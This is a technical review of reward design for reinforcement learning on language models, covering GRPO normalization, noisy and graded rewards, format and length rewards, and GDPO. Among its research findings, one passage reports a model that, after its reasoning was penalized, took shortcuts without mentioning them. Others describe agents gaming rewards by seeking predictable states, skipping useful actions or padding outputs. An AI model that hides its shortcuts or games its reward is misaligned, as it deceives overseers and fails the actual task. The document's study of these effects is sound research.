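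It is unclear why the binary reward failed. Yuan and colleagues argue that almost all responses scored 0 and the advantages vanished, but this does not fit their own numbers. The initial success rate was about 37%, and if it were the same for every claim, only 2.5% of groups of eight would have identical scores. They describe a typical group as having one to three successes. With two successes, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.73, yet they report advantages of about 0.12 that shrank to 0.04.

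The process reward also changes what the model learns. Its evidence and reasoning scores carry 60% of the weight, but they mainly check that the fields contain enough text and use permitted labels. Neither checks whether the quoted passage appears in the source. The share of valid outputs rose from 72% to 100%, which may account for part of the improvement in F1.

The model also became too ready to reject claims. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the diagnosis score, which gives more ways to earn partial credit when a claim is unsupported. On HaluEval, a benchmark of statements generated by language models, F1 fell from 42.0 to 39.4.

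### Small differences and the standard deviation

Graded rewards also make GRPO's division by the standard deviation riskier. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, compare two groups of three responses:

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.408 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 |
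| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.041 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 |

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a reward difference of 0.05 can count as much as a difference of 0.5. For example, suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed. If seven programs pass 50 of 100 tests and an eighth passes 51, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct program in a group of eight with binary rewards.

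Weng and colleagues trained models for instruction following and writing, with a reward that averages rubric scores, an overall quality score and the results of automatic checks. They replaced GRPO's advantage with

Aᵢ = 6 × (rᵢ − mean(r))

In an ablation with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the runs with and without the division performed similarly at first. The run without it then improved faster and peaked higher, both in training reward and on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions.

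They present this as a diagnostic experiment, and it does not isolate the effect of the relative weighting of groups. Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing every group by 0.167. If the typical standard deviation was larger or smaller than that, the average size of the updates changed too. Ge and colleagues used a control that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which would help separate the two effects.

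### Random noise in the reward

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reward dithering," creates small random differences between rewards by adding an independent random number to each one before computing GRPO's advantages. The noise averages zero and usually has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

In a group with one correct response out of eight, this noise typically shifts an advantage by only about 0.09. But in a unanimous group, the noise is the only difference between the rewards, and dividing by its standard deviation enlarges it to the same scale as the advantages in any other group. Eight correct responses might then get advantages between about −1.5 and +1.5 by chance. Reducing the noise tenfold would barely change this, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

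Wei and colleagues report higher accuracy on three datasets, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the first two and its vision-language version for Geometry3K:

| | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.9% | 39.0% | 40.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 48.0% | 43.1% |
| GRPO with Gaussian noise | 90.8% | 52.6% | 44.7% |

Training for 1,000 steps with noise added to the reward gave better results than training for 9,000 steps without it. The noise also improved Llama and Mistral models. Making the noise ten times larger lowered accuracy, and adding noise to a reward that was already continuous had no visible effect.

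Wei and colleagues explain the benefit with the bound of Razin and colleagues, in which the minimum training time falls as reward variance rises. The bound does not support this explanation, because it concerns differences in expected reward between responses, which independent noise does not change. A lower minimum also does not guarantee faster training. Even if the noise did count, adding its variance of about 0.0008 to an average reward variance of 0.05 would lower the bound by only about half a percent.

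Wei and colleagues themselves prove that without the division, the noise only adds variance to the gradient. With the division, unanimous groups still contribute nothing on average, but each adds as much noise as a mixed group, according to the rough model used earlier to compare the three rules. If 44% of groups are unanimous, as Bay and Yearick calculated for Big-Math, the squared noise of the batch rises by 79% with no additional signal.

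Any benefit must therefore come from how random updates affect later training. Clipping may favor tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability, so that random rewards reinforce its existing behavior. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over this explanation, in which some researchers found that random rewards do not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

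The effect of random rewards also depends on the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on identical responses with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from early in the next training stage. Over 16 runs on responses from the earlier checkpoint, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. The later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80%. Gains from random rewards can be large, but they vary so much that a few runs give a poor estimate of the average.

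Deng and colleagues replaced the robot's quality score with a random number. On one task, training with the random number needed 24% to 33% fewer trials at moderate weights. On another task, the policy never reached the target success rate.

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so ReDit's noise should produce advantages of only about 0.03 in a unanimous group. Yet ReDit improved Dr. GRPO's GSM8K accuracy by 1.6 points, nearly as much as the 1.7 points it added with GRPO. The enlarged noise in unanimous groups therefore cannot explain both gains.

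### Potential-based shaping

Researchers sometimes defend additional rewards by citing a theorem on potential-based reward shaping from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Let s be the current state, s′ the next state, and γ the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The theorem concerns a bonus at every step of the form

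F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this bonus never changes which policies are optimal. Adding any bonus without this form makes the wrong policies optimal in at least one environment.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and γ is usually 1. Over a response of T tokens, the bonuses add up to

Σ [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that ends, the potential Φ of the final state must be zero. The shaping bonuses for a response then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every response in the group therefore receives the same total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. As a result, true potential-based shaping has no effect in standard GRPO, which gives each response a single score. It can matter only if the algorithm assigns credit to separate parts of a response.

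Partial credit on a finished response does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the terminal potential Φ(s_T) would have to differ between responses. Without this restriction, the theorem would be false, because any bonus, even one for wrong answers, could be written as a terminal potential.

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites potential-based shaping to support a bonus for correct responses that resemble an expert's solution. The paper's own theorem on safe shaping is weaker. It guarantees only that, apart from a small format penalty, a correct response earns at least as much as it would without the bonus, and more than a wrong one.

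If a graded reward ranks correct responses above wrong ones, the best policy is still one that always answers correctly. For example, only a fully correct program has a pass rate of 1, so a policy that always writes correct programs is optimal under both the pass-rate and the binary reward. SEVA's process reward does not preserve this ranking, since a response with good reasoning and a wrong label earns about 0.63, while one with poor reasoning and the right label earns about 0.28.

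The ranking is not enough when the policy cannot always succeed. Suppose it can learn one of two habits for a type of problem. Brute force always passes 84% of the tests but never all of them. An efficient algorithm passes every test 30% of the time and otherwise passes 20% of them because of bugs. The expected rewards are:

| Reward | Brute force | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0.30 |
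| Pass rate | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Binary + λ × pass rate | 0.84λ | 0.30 + 0.44λ |

Brute force has the higher pass rate, even though it never solves the problem. The efficient algorithm earns the higher combined reward only if λ is below 0.75, so keeping λ below 1 does not guarantee that it will. If the efficient algorithm succeeded only 3% of the time, λ would have to be below 0.05. In a group where every program fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel such a small weight.

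## Format rewards

A format reward depends only on the layout of a response. Like partial credit, it can give different scores to responses whose answers are all wrong, so the policy can learn something even from a prompt it never solves. A short program can compute it without a reference answer. Format rewards made training collapse in some experiments and kept it stable in others.

### What a format reward checks

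Most format rewards check for one or more of these features:

- the reasoning is between one pair of tags and the answer between another
- the final answer is in a box, which in mathematical text means inside a particular LaTeX command
- the response ends right after the answer with the end-of-text token, which stops generation
- the output is valid JSON, a text format for structured data that other programs can read

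A rule can score the whole layout or give credit for each element. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, give a quarter of a point for each of four tags that appears exactly once. Their rule ignores tag order because the policy learned the right order without being rewarded for it. They found that simple sums like this often worked best and that more complex rules could lower accuracy.

Designers add format rewards partly so that the checker can find the final answer, since it may reject a correct answer that appears in an unexpected place. Other software may also depend on the layout, for example to hide the reasoning from the user or to carry out a command in the response. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that pretrained models often fail to stop properly and produce irrelevant or overlong text. A rule about how the response must end can discourage this.

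DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained without supervised fine-tuning, was rewarded for putting its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. Because this format reward had the same weight as the correctness reward, a wrong answer in the right format could still earn half the maximum reward.

### From early spread to near-unanimous compliance

A format reward usually has a strong effect early in training and almost none later. Let c be the compliance rate, the probability that a response follows the format. Replacing p with c in the earlier formulas for binary rewards gives the spread of the format reward and the share of groups in which either all responses follow the format or none do. The last column of the table assumes that format and correctness each add 1 to the reward, that 20% of answers are correct, and that compliance is independent of correctness.

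| Compliance rate | Spread of the format reward | Groups of 8 that agree on format | Format's share of the total reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 92% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 43% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.8% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 43% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 92% | 6% |

When half the responses comply with the required format, format accounts for more of the variance in reward than correctness does. At 99% compliance, all eight responses in most groups receive the same format reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Lu and colleagues rely on this when they give every response a format reward of 1 on prompts with no layout requirement, which keeps the scale of the total reward consistent without changing any advantage.

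A format reward gives little signal when the policy almost never or almost always uses the format, so the prompt matters a great deal at the start of training. Some of the prompts in *PrAg-PO* already include the response's opening tag, which made training converge faster.

Policies learn a format quickly because the same format suits every prompt, so all the prompts in a batch push the policy in the same direction. By contrast, a method that solves one problem may help with few others.

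Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, observed this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a format reward alone. They used a program to check whether each answer was valid mathematical notation, but did not compare it with a reference answer. For about the first 15 steps, accuracy rose as fast as it did with a correctness reward, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The policy trained on format then barely improved, even after 100 steps.

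*RL-Struct* (2025) similarly reports that models learn to produce valid JSON syntax before accurate content. The paper also argues that its combination of rewards reduces gradient variance, but does not measure it directly. Syntax rewards can increase the spread of rewards early in training without making the update less noisy.

Rare formatting mistakes still matter late in training. Suppose correctness and format are each worth 1, and all eight responses in a group are correct but one breaks the format. Seven responses earn 2 and one earns 1, so GRPO gives the last one an advantage of −2.65, the same as a lone wrong answer would get in a group of correct ones. In other groups, the effect of a formatting mistake depends on how the designer weights and combines the two rewards.

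### Experiments in which format rewards did harm

Zeng and colleagues trained ten pretrained models with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems each. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for format. They compared it with a stricter rule that gave −1 to any response without a boxed answer.

With the stricter rule, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer, its accuracy did not improve, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and trained normally at first, but it later lost accuracy and its reasoning became much shorter. The evidence is training curves for one penalty size.

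The advantages show how such a penalty can harm a policy that rarely uses boxes. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers without a box, one wrong answer in a box, and five wrong answers without one:

| Response | Reward for correctness only | Advantage | Reward with the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box (2 responses) | 1 | +1.73 | −1 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, in a box (1 response) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +2.65 |
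| Wrong, no box (5 responses) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.38 |

With the penalty, the update discourages the two correct responses and strongly reinforces a wrong one. The policy may eventually learn to use boxes, but until then it gets little useful information about mathematics.

This does not explain the later decline of Qwen-2.5-7B, which already used boxes. One possible cause is the limit on response length. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer has no box and earns −1, while a short wrong answer in a box earns 0. The penalty therefore favors short reasoning, which fits the observed drop in length, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

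*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames. It can then request more frames from part of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,392 examples taught it how to write these actions. During reinforcement learning with a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped requesting frames and looking up frame numbers.

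An action could contain a format error, which cost the model the whole reward, while an immediate answer was almost certain to earn the format reward. Let f be the format reward and e the probability of a format error when the model uses actions. Let a₀ be its accuracy when it answers immediately and a₁ its accuracy when its actions succeed. The expected rewards are:

immediate answer: f + a₀

answer after actions: (1 − e)(f + a₁)

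For example, suppose that a₀ = 0.30, a₁ = 0.45 and e = 0.2. Without a format reward, using actions earns 0.36 on average and answering immediately earns 0.30. With f = 1, answering immediately earns more, 1.30 compared with 1.16 for using actions. Using actions earns more only if the format reward is below 0.3.

He and colleagues removed the format reward. Training still discouraged malformed actions, because an invalid action ended the attempt and ruled out the accuracy reward. They also tried a bonus for using actions whether or not the final answer was right, but this often led the model to repeat one simple action while its reasoning turned into repetitive text.

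Lu and colleagues tested a rule meant to stop the policy from writing gibberish after its answer. The rule gave the format reward only if fewer than about 70 characters followed the boxed answer. They report that it could cause an early collapse and much worse performance, but give no figures.

### Learning a format without a separate reward

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models using PPO without a format reward, and the share of responses in the required format still rose rapidly. With a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's model trained from the same base model, their 32-billion-parameter model scored higher on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The two projects also used different training data and algorithms, so this lead does not measure the effect of leaving out the format reward.

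Training still rewarded the format indirectly, because the checker read only the text between the answer tags and gave a correct answer anywhere else a reward of 0. If a policy solves a fraction p of the problems, its average reward is p with the tags and 0 without them. Using the tags therefore raises the average reward by 0.3 for a policy that solves 30% of the problems, but by only 0.01 for one that solves 1%.

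Two choices made the indirect incentive effective. The prompt described the format and supplied the first tag, so even the untrained model often followed the format. Hu and colleagues also removed problems that a model had never solved in a preliminary test, so correct answers were common enough to reinforce the tags. A weaker policy or harder problems might still require a separate format reward.

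### Experiments in which format rewards helped

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer factual questions by imitating a search engine. In a single response, the model writes its reasoning, a search query, the information the search might return, and an answer, each in its own tags. A correct answer earns 0.9 points, and the right format earns another 0.1.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better on all six question-answering benchmarks when trained with the format reward. Without it, their responses became much longer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the structure helps the model organize its reasoning and recall relevant knowledge.

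Part of the gain may also come from how the trainer used the tags. It excluded the text between the information tags from the loss, which improved results in a separate experiment. If a policy without a format reward stops writing those tags correctly, the trainer can no longer identify the text to exclude. The comparison does not separate this effect from any benefit to the reasoning itself.

The main experiment in *PrAg-PO* also supports using format rewards. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 13 prompt templates. Some required tags for reasoning and answers, some required a separate section for checking the solution, and others did not specify a layout. Each template had its own format reward, and all eight responses in a group used the same template.

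With the format rewards, the policy kept improving for more than 2,000 steps. Without them, it had lower accuracy throughout and collapsed after about 1,500 steps. The policy trained without format rewards also largely ignored the template instructions and wrote free-form solutions to every problem.

The benefit seems to come from the variety of responses during training. Lu and colleagues tested every checkpoint with the model's default template, so knowing how to use the other templates did not earn a policy any points. The trained policy also performed about equally well with each of several templates. The method averaged 45.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for GRPO and 44.1% for DAPO, which used a single template. The standard deviations in the paper come from evaluating the same checkpoint five times, so they do not include variation between training runs.

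In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models of 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters without supervised examples of human reasoning. They compared two format rules on the smaller model. The loose rule required only tags around the reasoning. The strict rule also required answer tags, followed immediately by the end-of-text token.

Under the loose rule, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The policy was adding endless garbled text after its answers. The strict rule stopped this by giving no credit to responses that did not end properly. Tang and colleagues then used the strict rule in every training stage, including those of the trillion-parameter model.

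Garbled text can spread in this way because a positive advantage also reinforces any meaningless tokens that follow a correct answer. The loss in the first training stage summed over all tokens without dividing by response length, so longer responses also had more influence. In another comparison with the same model, dividing by length kept responses from growing, so the loose rule might do less damage with a loss that does this.

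### What separates the cases

The experiments differ in three ways that could explain their results: how often the policy complied before training, how large the format reward was, and whether the rule closed a loophole in the correctness reward.

| Experiment | Compliance at the start | Size of the format reward | Loophole it closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | low | penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer | none | collapse |
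| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | high | same penalty | none | lower accuracy later in training |
| He and colleagues | taught beforehand, but actions could fail | similar to the reward for accuracy | none | actions nearly disappeared |
| Hu and colleagues | high with the chosen prompt | no separate reward | none | policy learned the format anyway |
| Fan and colleagues | not reported | one ninth of the reward for accuracy | rapid growth in length | higher accuracy |
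| Lu and colleagues, 13 templates | policy ignored many templates unless rewarded | equal to the reward for accuracy | using one layout for every prompt | higher accuracy, later collapse |
| Tang and colleagues, strict rule | not reported | equal to the reward for accuracy | text after the answer | controlled length |

A large format reward did harm where following the format conflicted with solving the problem. Llama-3.1-8B could lose points for a correct answer that was not boxed, and the video model could keep its format reward by skipping useful actions. In *PrAg-PO* and *Ring-Zero*, training still benefited even though the format reward could be as large as the correctness reward, so size alone does not explain the results.

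A model that usually follows the required format before training has less need for a format reward, because it has little left to learn. A penalty can still harm it, as the decline of Qwen-2.5-7B shows. A model that rarely follows the format has more to gain, but partial credit for individual tags is less risky for it than a penalty that cancels the credit for a correct answer.

The third difference fits the results best. All three format rewards that helped prevented something a correctness reward alone would have allowed, such as endless text or a single layout for every prompt. But in *FrameThinker*, the software already punished malformed actions, so the format reward mainly added another reason to avoid them.

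A format rule that closes a loophole can still fail. The 70-character rule in *PrAg-PO* had the same purpose as the strict rule in *Ring-Zero* and allowed more text after the answer, yet it caused a collapse while the strict rule worked. The models differed in size by a factor of about 70, and the strict rule gave the policy a clear place to stop, at the closing answer tag. Neither paper tests which difference mattered.

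Larger models may need less help with formatting. Tang and colleagues had to add a special reward to get structured solutions and self-checking from the 104-billion-parameter model. The trillion-parameter model began to number its steps and check its work without that reward, though they still applied the strict rule about tags and endings to it.

### Training on format and length without reference answers

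A format reward loses its spread once the policy complies, so Xin and colleagues added a second signal that also needs no reference answer. Their length reward depends on x, the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum:

length reward = 1 − (1 − 2x)² for x up to 0.5

length reward = 1 − 2(2x − 1)² for x above 0.5

The length reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the limit. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, the reward peaked at 1,536. A response in the right format earns 1 plus the length reward, while one in the wrong format earns at most 0. Even when all eight responses use the right format, their lengths usually differ, so their rewards do too and the policy can still learn from them.

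The researchers trained six models with GRPO and averaged their accuracy over AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023:

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B, based on Llama 3.1 | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
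| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined format and length reward led to an average score 3.8 points higher than the correctness reward did. More than half of this lead comes from two additional AIME problems, because AIME has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average. The result supports a claim that the two rewards performed similarly, but it is weak evidence that the format and length reward is better.

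Xin and colleagues report that rewarding format and length gives every model more than 90% of the performance it reaches with the correctness reward. This figure compares final scores, which include what the model could do before training. The format and length reward produced 78% of the correctness reward's gain in score for the 72-billion-parameter model, 85% for OctoThinker and 88% for Mathstral. Rewarding format alone produced only 59% of the gain for OctoThinker and 44% for Mathstral.

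The reward also worked when it peaked at lengths other than half the maximum, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaging between 55.4 and 57.4 for peaks at 40%, 60% or 80%. Responses grew until they were cut off when the peak was at the limit, and kept shrinking when it was at 10%. The model still averaged 55.0 with clipping turned off, so the gain does not depend on the clipping effect that some researchers use to explain improvements from random rewards.

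Neither reward contains information about which answers are correct, so Xin and colleagues argue that training mostly brings out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often finds the right answer in at least one of 64 attempts, though its accuracy on a single attempt is much lower. Discouraging very long responses can also help directly, because a response that reaches the length limit may never give an answer.

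Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to format its answers so that the checker can read them. DeepSeek-Math-7B solved 1.0% of MATH500 before training in these experiments, but Zeng and colleagues measured 19.4% for the same untrained model. Since the starting score depends so much on the evaluation setup, better formatting could raise it considerably.

### Formats from pretraining

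A correctness reward can also make a policy settle on one format. *Echo Chamber* (2025) studied this with small models pretrained from scratch on known mixtures of datasets. Some datasets contained math solutions written in Python code and others contained solutions in ordinary text, so a response's format showed which dataset it resembled. During reinforcement learning, the models quickly settled on one dataset's format and nearly stopped using the others. Accuracy rose most during the same period. Among models pretrained on the same mixture, smaller ones could settle on code and larger ones on text.

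A simple model explains why this can happen without a format reward. Suppose a policy uses code with probability q and text otherwise, and let a and b be the success rates of the two formats. If one adjustable logit controls the choice, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to that logit is:

q(1 − q)(a − b)

The policy moves toward the more successful format until it rarely uses the other. If code succeeds 60% of the time and text 40%, a policy that starts by using each equally can raise its accuracy from 50% to 60% without getting better at either. The gradient also shrinks as either format's share approaches zero, so a rarely used format has little chance to spread, even if it works better.

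Training signals applied to text can also change what a model writes more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

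## Combining format and correctness rewards

Most recipes that use a format reward multiply it by a weight and add it to the correctness reward. In GRPO, the weight has no effect in a group where every final answer is wrong, so a format reward worth 0.1 changes the policy as strongly as one worth 1.

### Why the weight cancels

Let fᵢ be 1 if response i follows the format and 0 otherwise, and let w be the weight of the format reward. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the total reward of response i is w·fᵢ. The mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to w, so w cancels:

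Aᵢ = (w·fᵢ − w·mean(f)) / (w·std(f)) = (fᵢ − mean(f)) / std(f)

Suppose that three of eight wrong responses follow the format:

| Format weight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage with the format | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.0375 | 0.0484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

If only one of the eight responses follows the format, its advantage is +2.65, the same as the only correct response in a group would get. The weight also cancels when all the answers are correct. Dr. GRPO keeps the weight because it does not divide by the standard deviation. With a weight of 0.1, its advantages for the group in the table are +0.0625 and −0.0375.

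Lowering the format weight w reduces the influence of format in a group with both right and wrong answers. In a group where half the answers are correct, half the responses follow the format, and the two are unrelated, following the format raises a response's advantage by 1.41 if w = 1 and by 0.20 if w = 0.1. In an all-wrong group where half the responses follow the format, it raises the advantage by 2 at either weight. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight are all wrong, so lowering the weight reduces the influence of format in only about a third of the groups.

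### The Dark Room study

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this cancellation can do. Wang trained language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters as agents, mainly in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step, it also predicted simple features of its next observation, such as the agent's location, and a program checked the prediction. The agent received an additional reward of 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. These additional rewards add up to at most 0.1 per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

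All eleven runs that kept this small reward and GRPO's usual division collapsed. In ALFWorld, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to about zero. The agents had settled into situations where they could predict every observation.

Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the final success rate was 1% or lower in every case. A run that gradually reduced the weight also collapsed. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed helped less and left a shortfall of 9.9 points.

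The prediction reward differs from a format reward in two ways that probably made the collapse worse. The software computed one mean and standard deviation over all the steps of four attempts, up to 200 values, which allows advantages as large as 14. With a group of eight single responses, the largest possible advantage is 2.65. The prediction reward also kept varying throughout training, while a format reward stops varying once every response follows the format. In Wang's comparison, a confidence reward that soon became nearly equal for all responses did not cause a collapse, which suggests that the continued variation matters.

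### Hard problems and the debiased reward

Format can outweigh correctness on hard problems even without GRPO's division. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyze a reward of α for a correct answer in the right format, β for a wrong answer in the right format, and γ for anything else. With p as the success rate and c as the compliance rate, the expected update is:

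(α − β)∇p + (β − γ)∇c

They interpret it as pulling the policy's reasoning toward a mixture of reasoning that leads to correct answers, with weight (α − β)p, and reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers, with weight (β − γ)c. If correctness is worth 1 and format 0.1, then α = 1.1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0. On a problem with p = 1% and c = 90%, the weights are 0.01 and 0.09, so nine tenths of the mixture is reasoning that only needs to end in the right format.

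These shares overstate the effect of format when compliance is already high, because most of the policy's reasoning then leads to a well-formatted answer. If each rate has its own adjustable logit, the correctness term in this example is 0.0099, while the format term is 0.025 at 50% compliance, 0.009 at 90% and 0.001 at 99%. Format therefore dominates on hard problems mainly while the policy is still learning the format.

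Zhou and colleagues point out that only the differences α − β and β − γ matter, so making the reward for well-formatted wrong answers negative does not by itself discourage them. For example, *FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on financial questions, gave −2 for a wrong format, −1.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and +2 for a correct answer in the right format. Adding 2 to each reward, to get 0, 0.5 and 4, would give the same expected update.

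The correction that Zhou and colleagues propose divides each part of the reward by its own rate of success:

reward = (α − β)/p if the answer is correct, plus (β − γ)/c if the format is right

The trainer estimates p and c from the sampled responses. In the example, the share of the mixture that comes from correct reasoning rises from 10% to 91% and no longer depends on the problem's difficulty. The expected update becomes (α − β)∇log p + (β − γ)∇log c, so the objective for correctness is the same as in Maximum Likelihood RL, with the same increase in noise.

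The correction has no effect on a group without a correct response, because there is no correctness reward to enlarge. At p = 1%, 92% of groups of eight have no correct response. If the trainer then divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, as in GRPO, the format weight cancels in those groups as before. Zhou and colleagues derive the correction in an appendix, but their main experiments test a different method based on supervised fine-tuning.

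### GDPO: normalizing each reward separately

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), a method from NVIDIA, keeps the weights by changing the order of the steps. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the total, while GDPO normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

Aᵢ = w₁ × (r₁ᵢ − mean(r₁))/std(r₁) + w₂ × (r₂ᵢ − mean(r₂))/std(r₂)

In the all-wrong group from the first table, a format weight of 0.1 now gives advantages of +0.129 and −0.077. The weights must multiply the normalized values, because a weight applied to a reward before normalization cancels in every group, including those with mixed answers.

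The last step subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides the result by the batch standard deviation, so that adding more rewards does not enlarge the updates. Without this step, some of the researchers' runs failed to converge.

*GDPO* illustrates the difference with two responses and two binary rewards, here correctness and format. The advantages below use the sample standard deviation and leave out the batch step:

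| Response 1 earns | Response 2 earns | GRPO's advantages | GDPO's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither reward | one reward | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| neither reward | both rewards | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| one reward | the same one and the other | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GRPO gives a response that earns both rewards no more credit than one that earns a single reward, while GDPO gives the response with both rewards twice as much.

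GDPO does not resolve every tie, however. In one of the paper's examples, three responses each earn one point in total, the first two from one reward and the third from the other. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are all zero here, although the paper says they are not. Each response earns exactly one of the two rewards, so the normalized values of one reward are the negatives of the other's, and they cancel when added.

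The paper also counts how many distinct advantage values each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most. This count is weak evidence of better updates, since adding random noise to the rewards would increase it too.

### Results on tool calls and length limits

The tool-calling experiment used 4,000 training examples, four responses per prompt and 100 training steps. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 according to how well the tool names and arguments matched a reference. The results are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for using software tools:

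| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Removing the division fixed the training of Wang's agents, but here it left the model unable to produce the required format. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the format reward had only a sixth of the correctness reward's range. GRPO's division enlarges format differences in groups whose tool calls are all equally good. Without it, those differences stay small next to the correctness differences elsewhere in the batch. If so, amplifying a small reward helps when the policy needs to learn what that reward measures, and harms training when the reward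 distracts from the task.

A second experiment trained three models on mathematics for 500 steps, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Like a format reward, the length reward ignores whether the answer is right. The table compares accuracy after training:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GRPO | GDPO | DeepSeek-R1-7B, GRPO | GDPO | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
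| MATH | 83.6% | 86.2% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| AIME | 23.1% | 29.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| AMC | 64.5% | 69.0% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Minerva | 43.5% | 44.0% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.3% | 46.6% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 66.8% | 67.5% |

GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons, tied in one and was less accurate in four. It exceeded the length limit less often in all fifteen. Most of its clear gains in accuracy came from the smallest model. The largest gain, 6.3 points on AIME, amounts to about two of 30 problems. Both methods lowered the accuracy of all three models on AIME. Before training, the models scored 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7% on that benchmark and exceeded the length limit in 71% to 92% of their responses.

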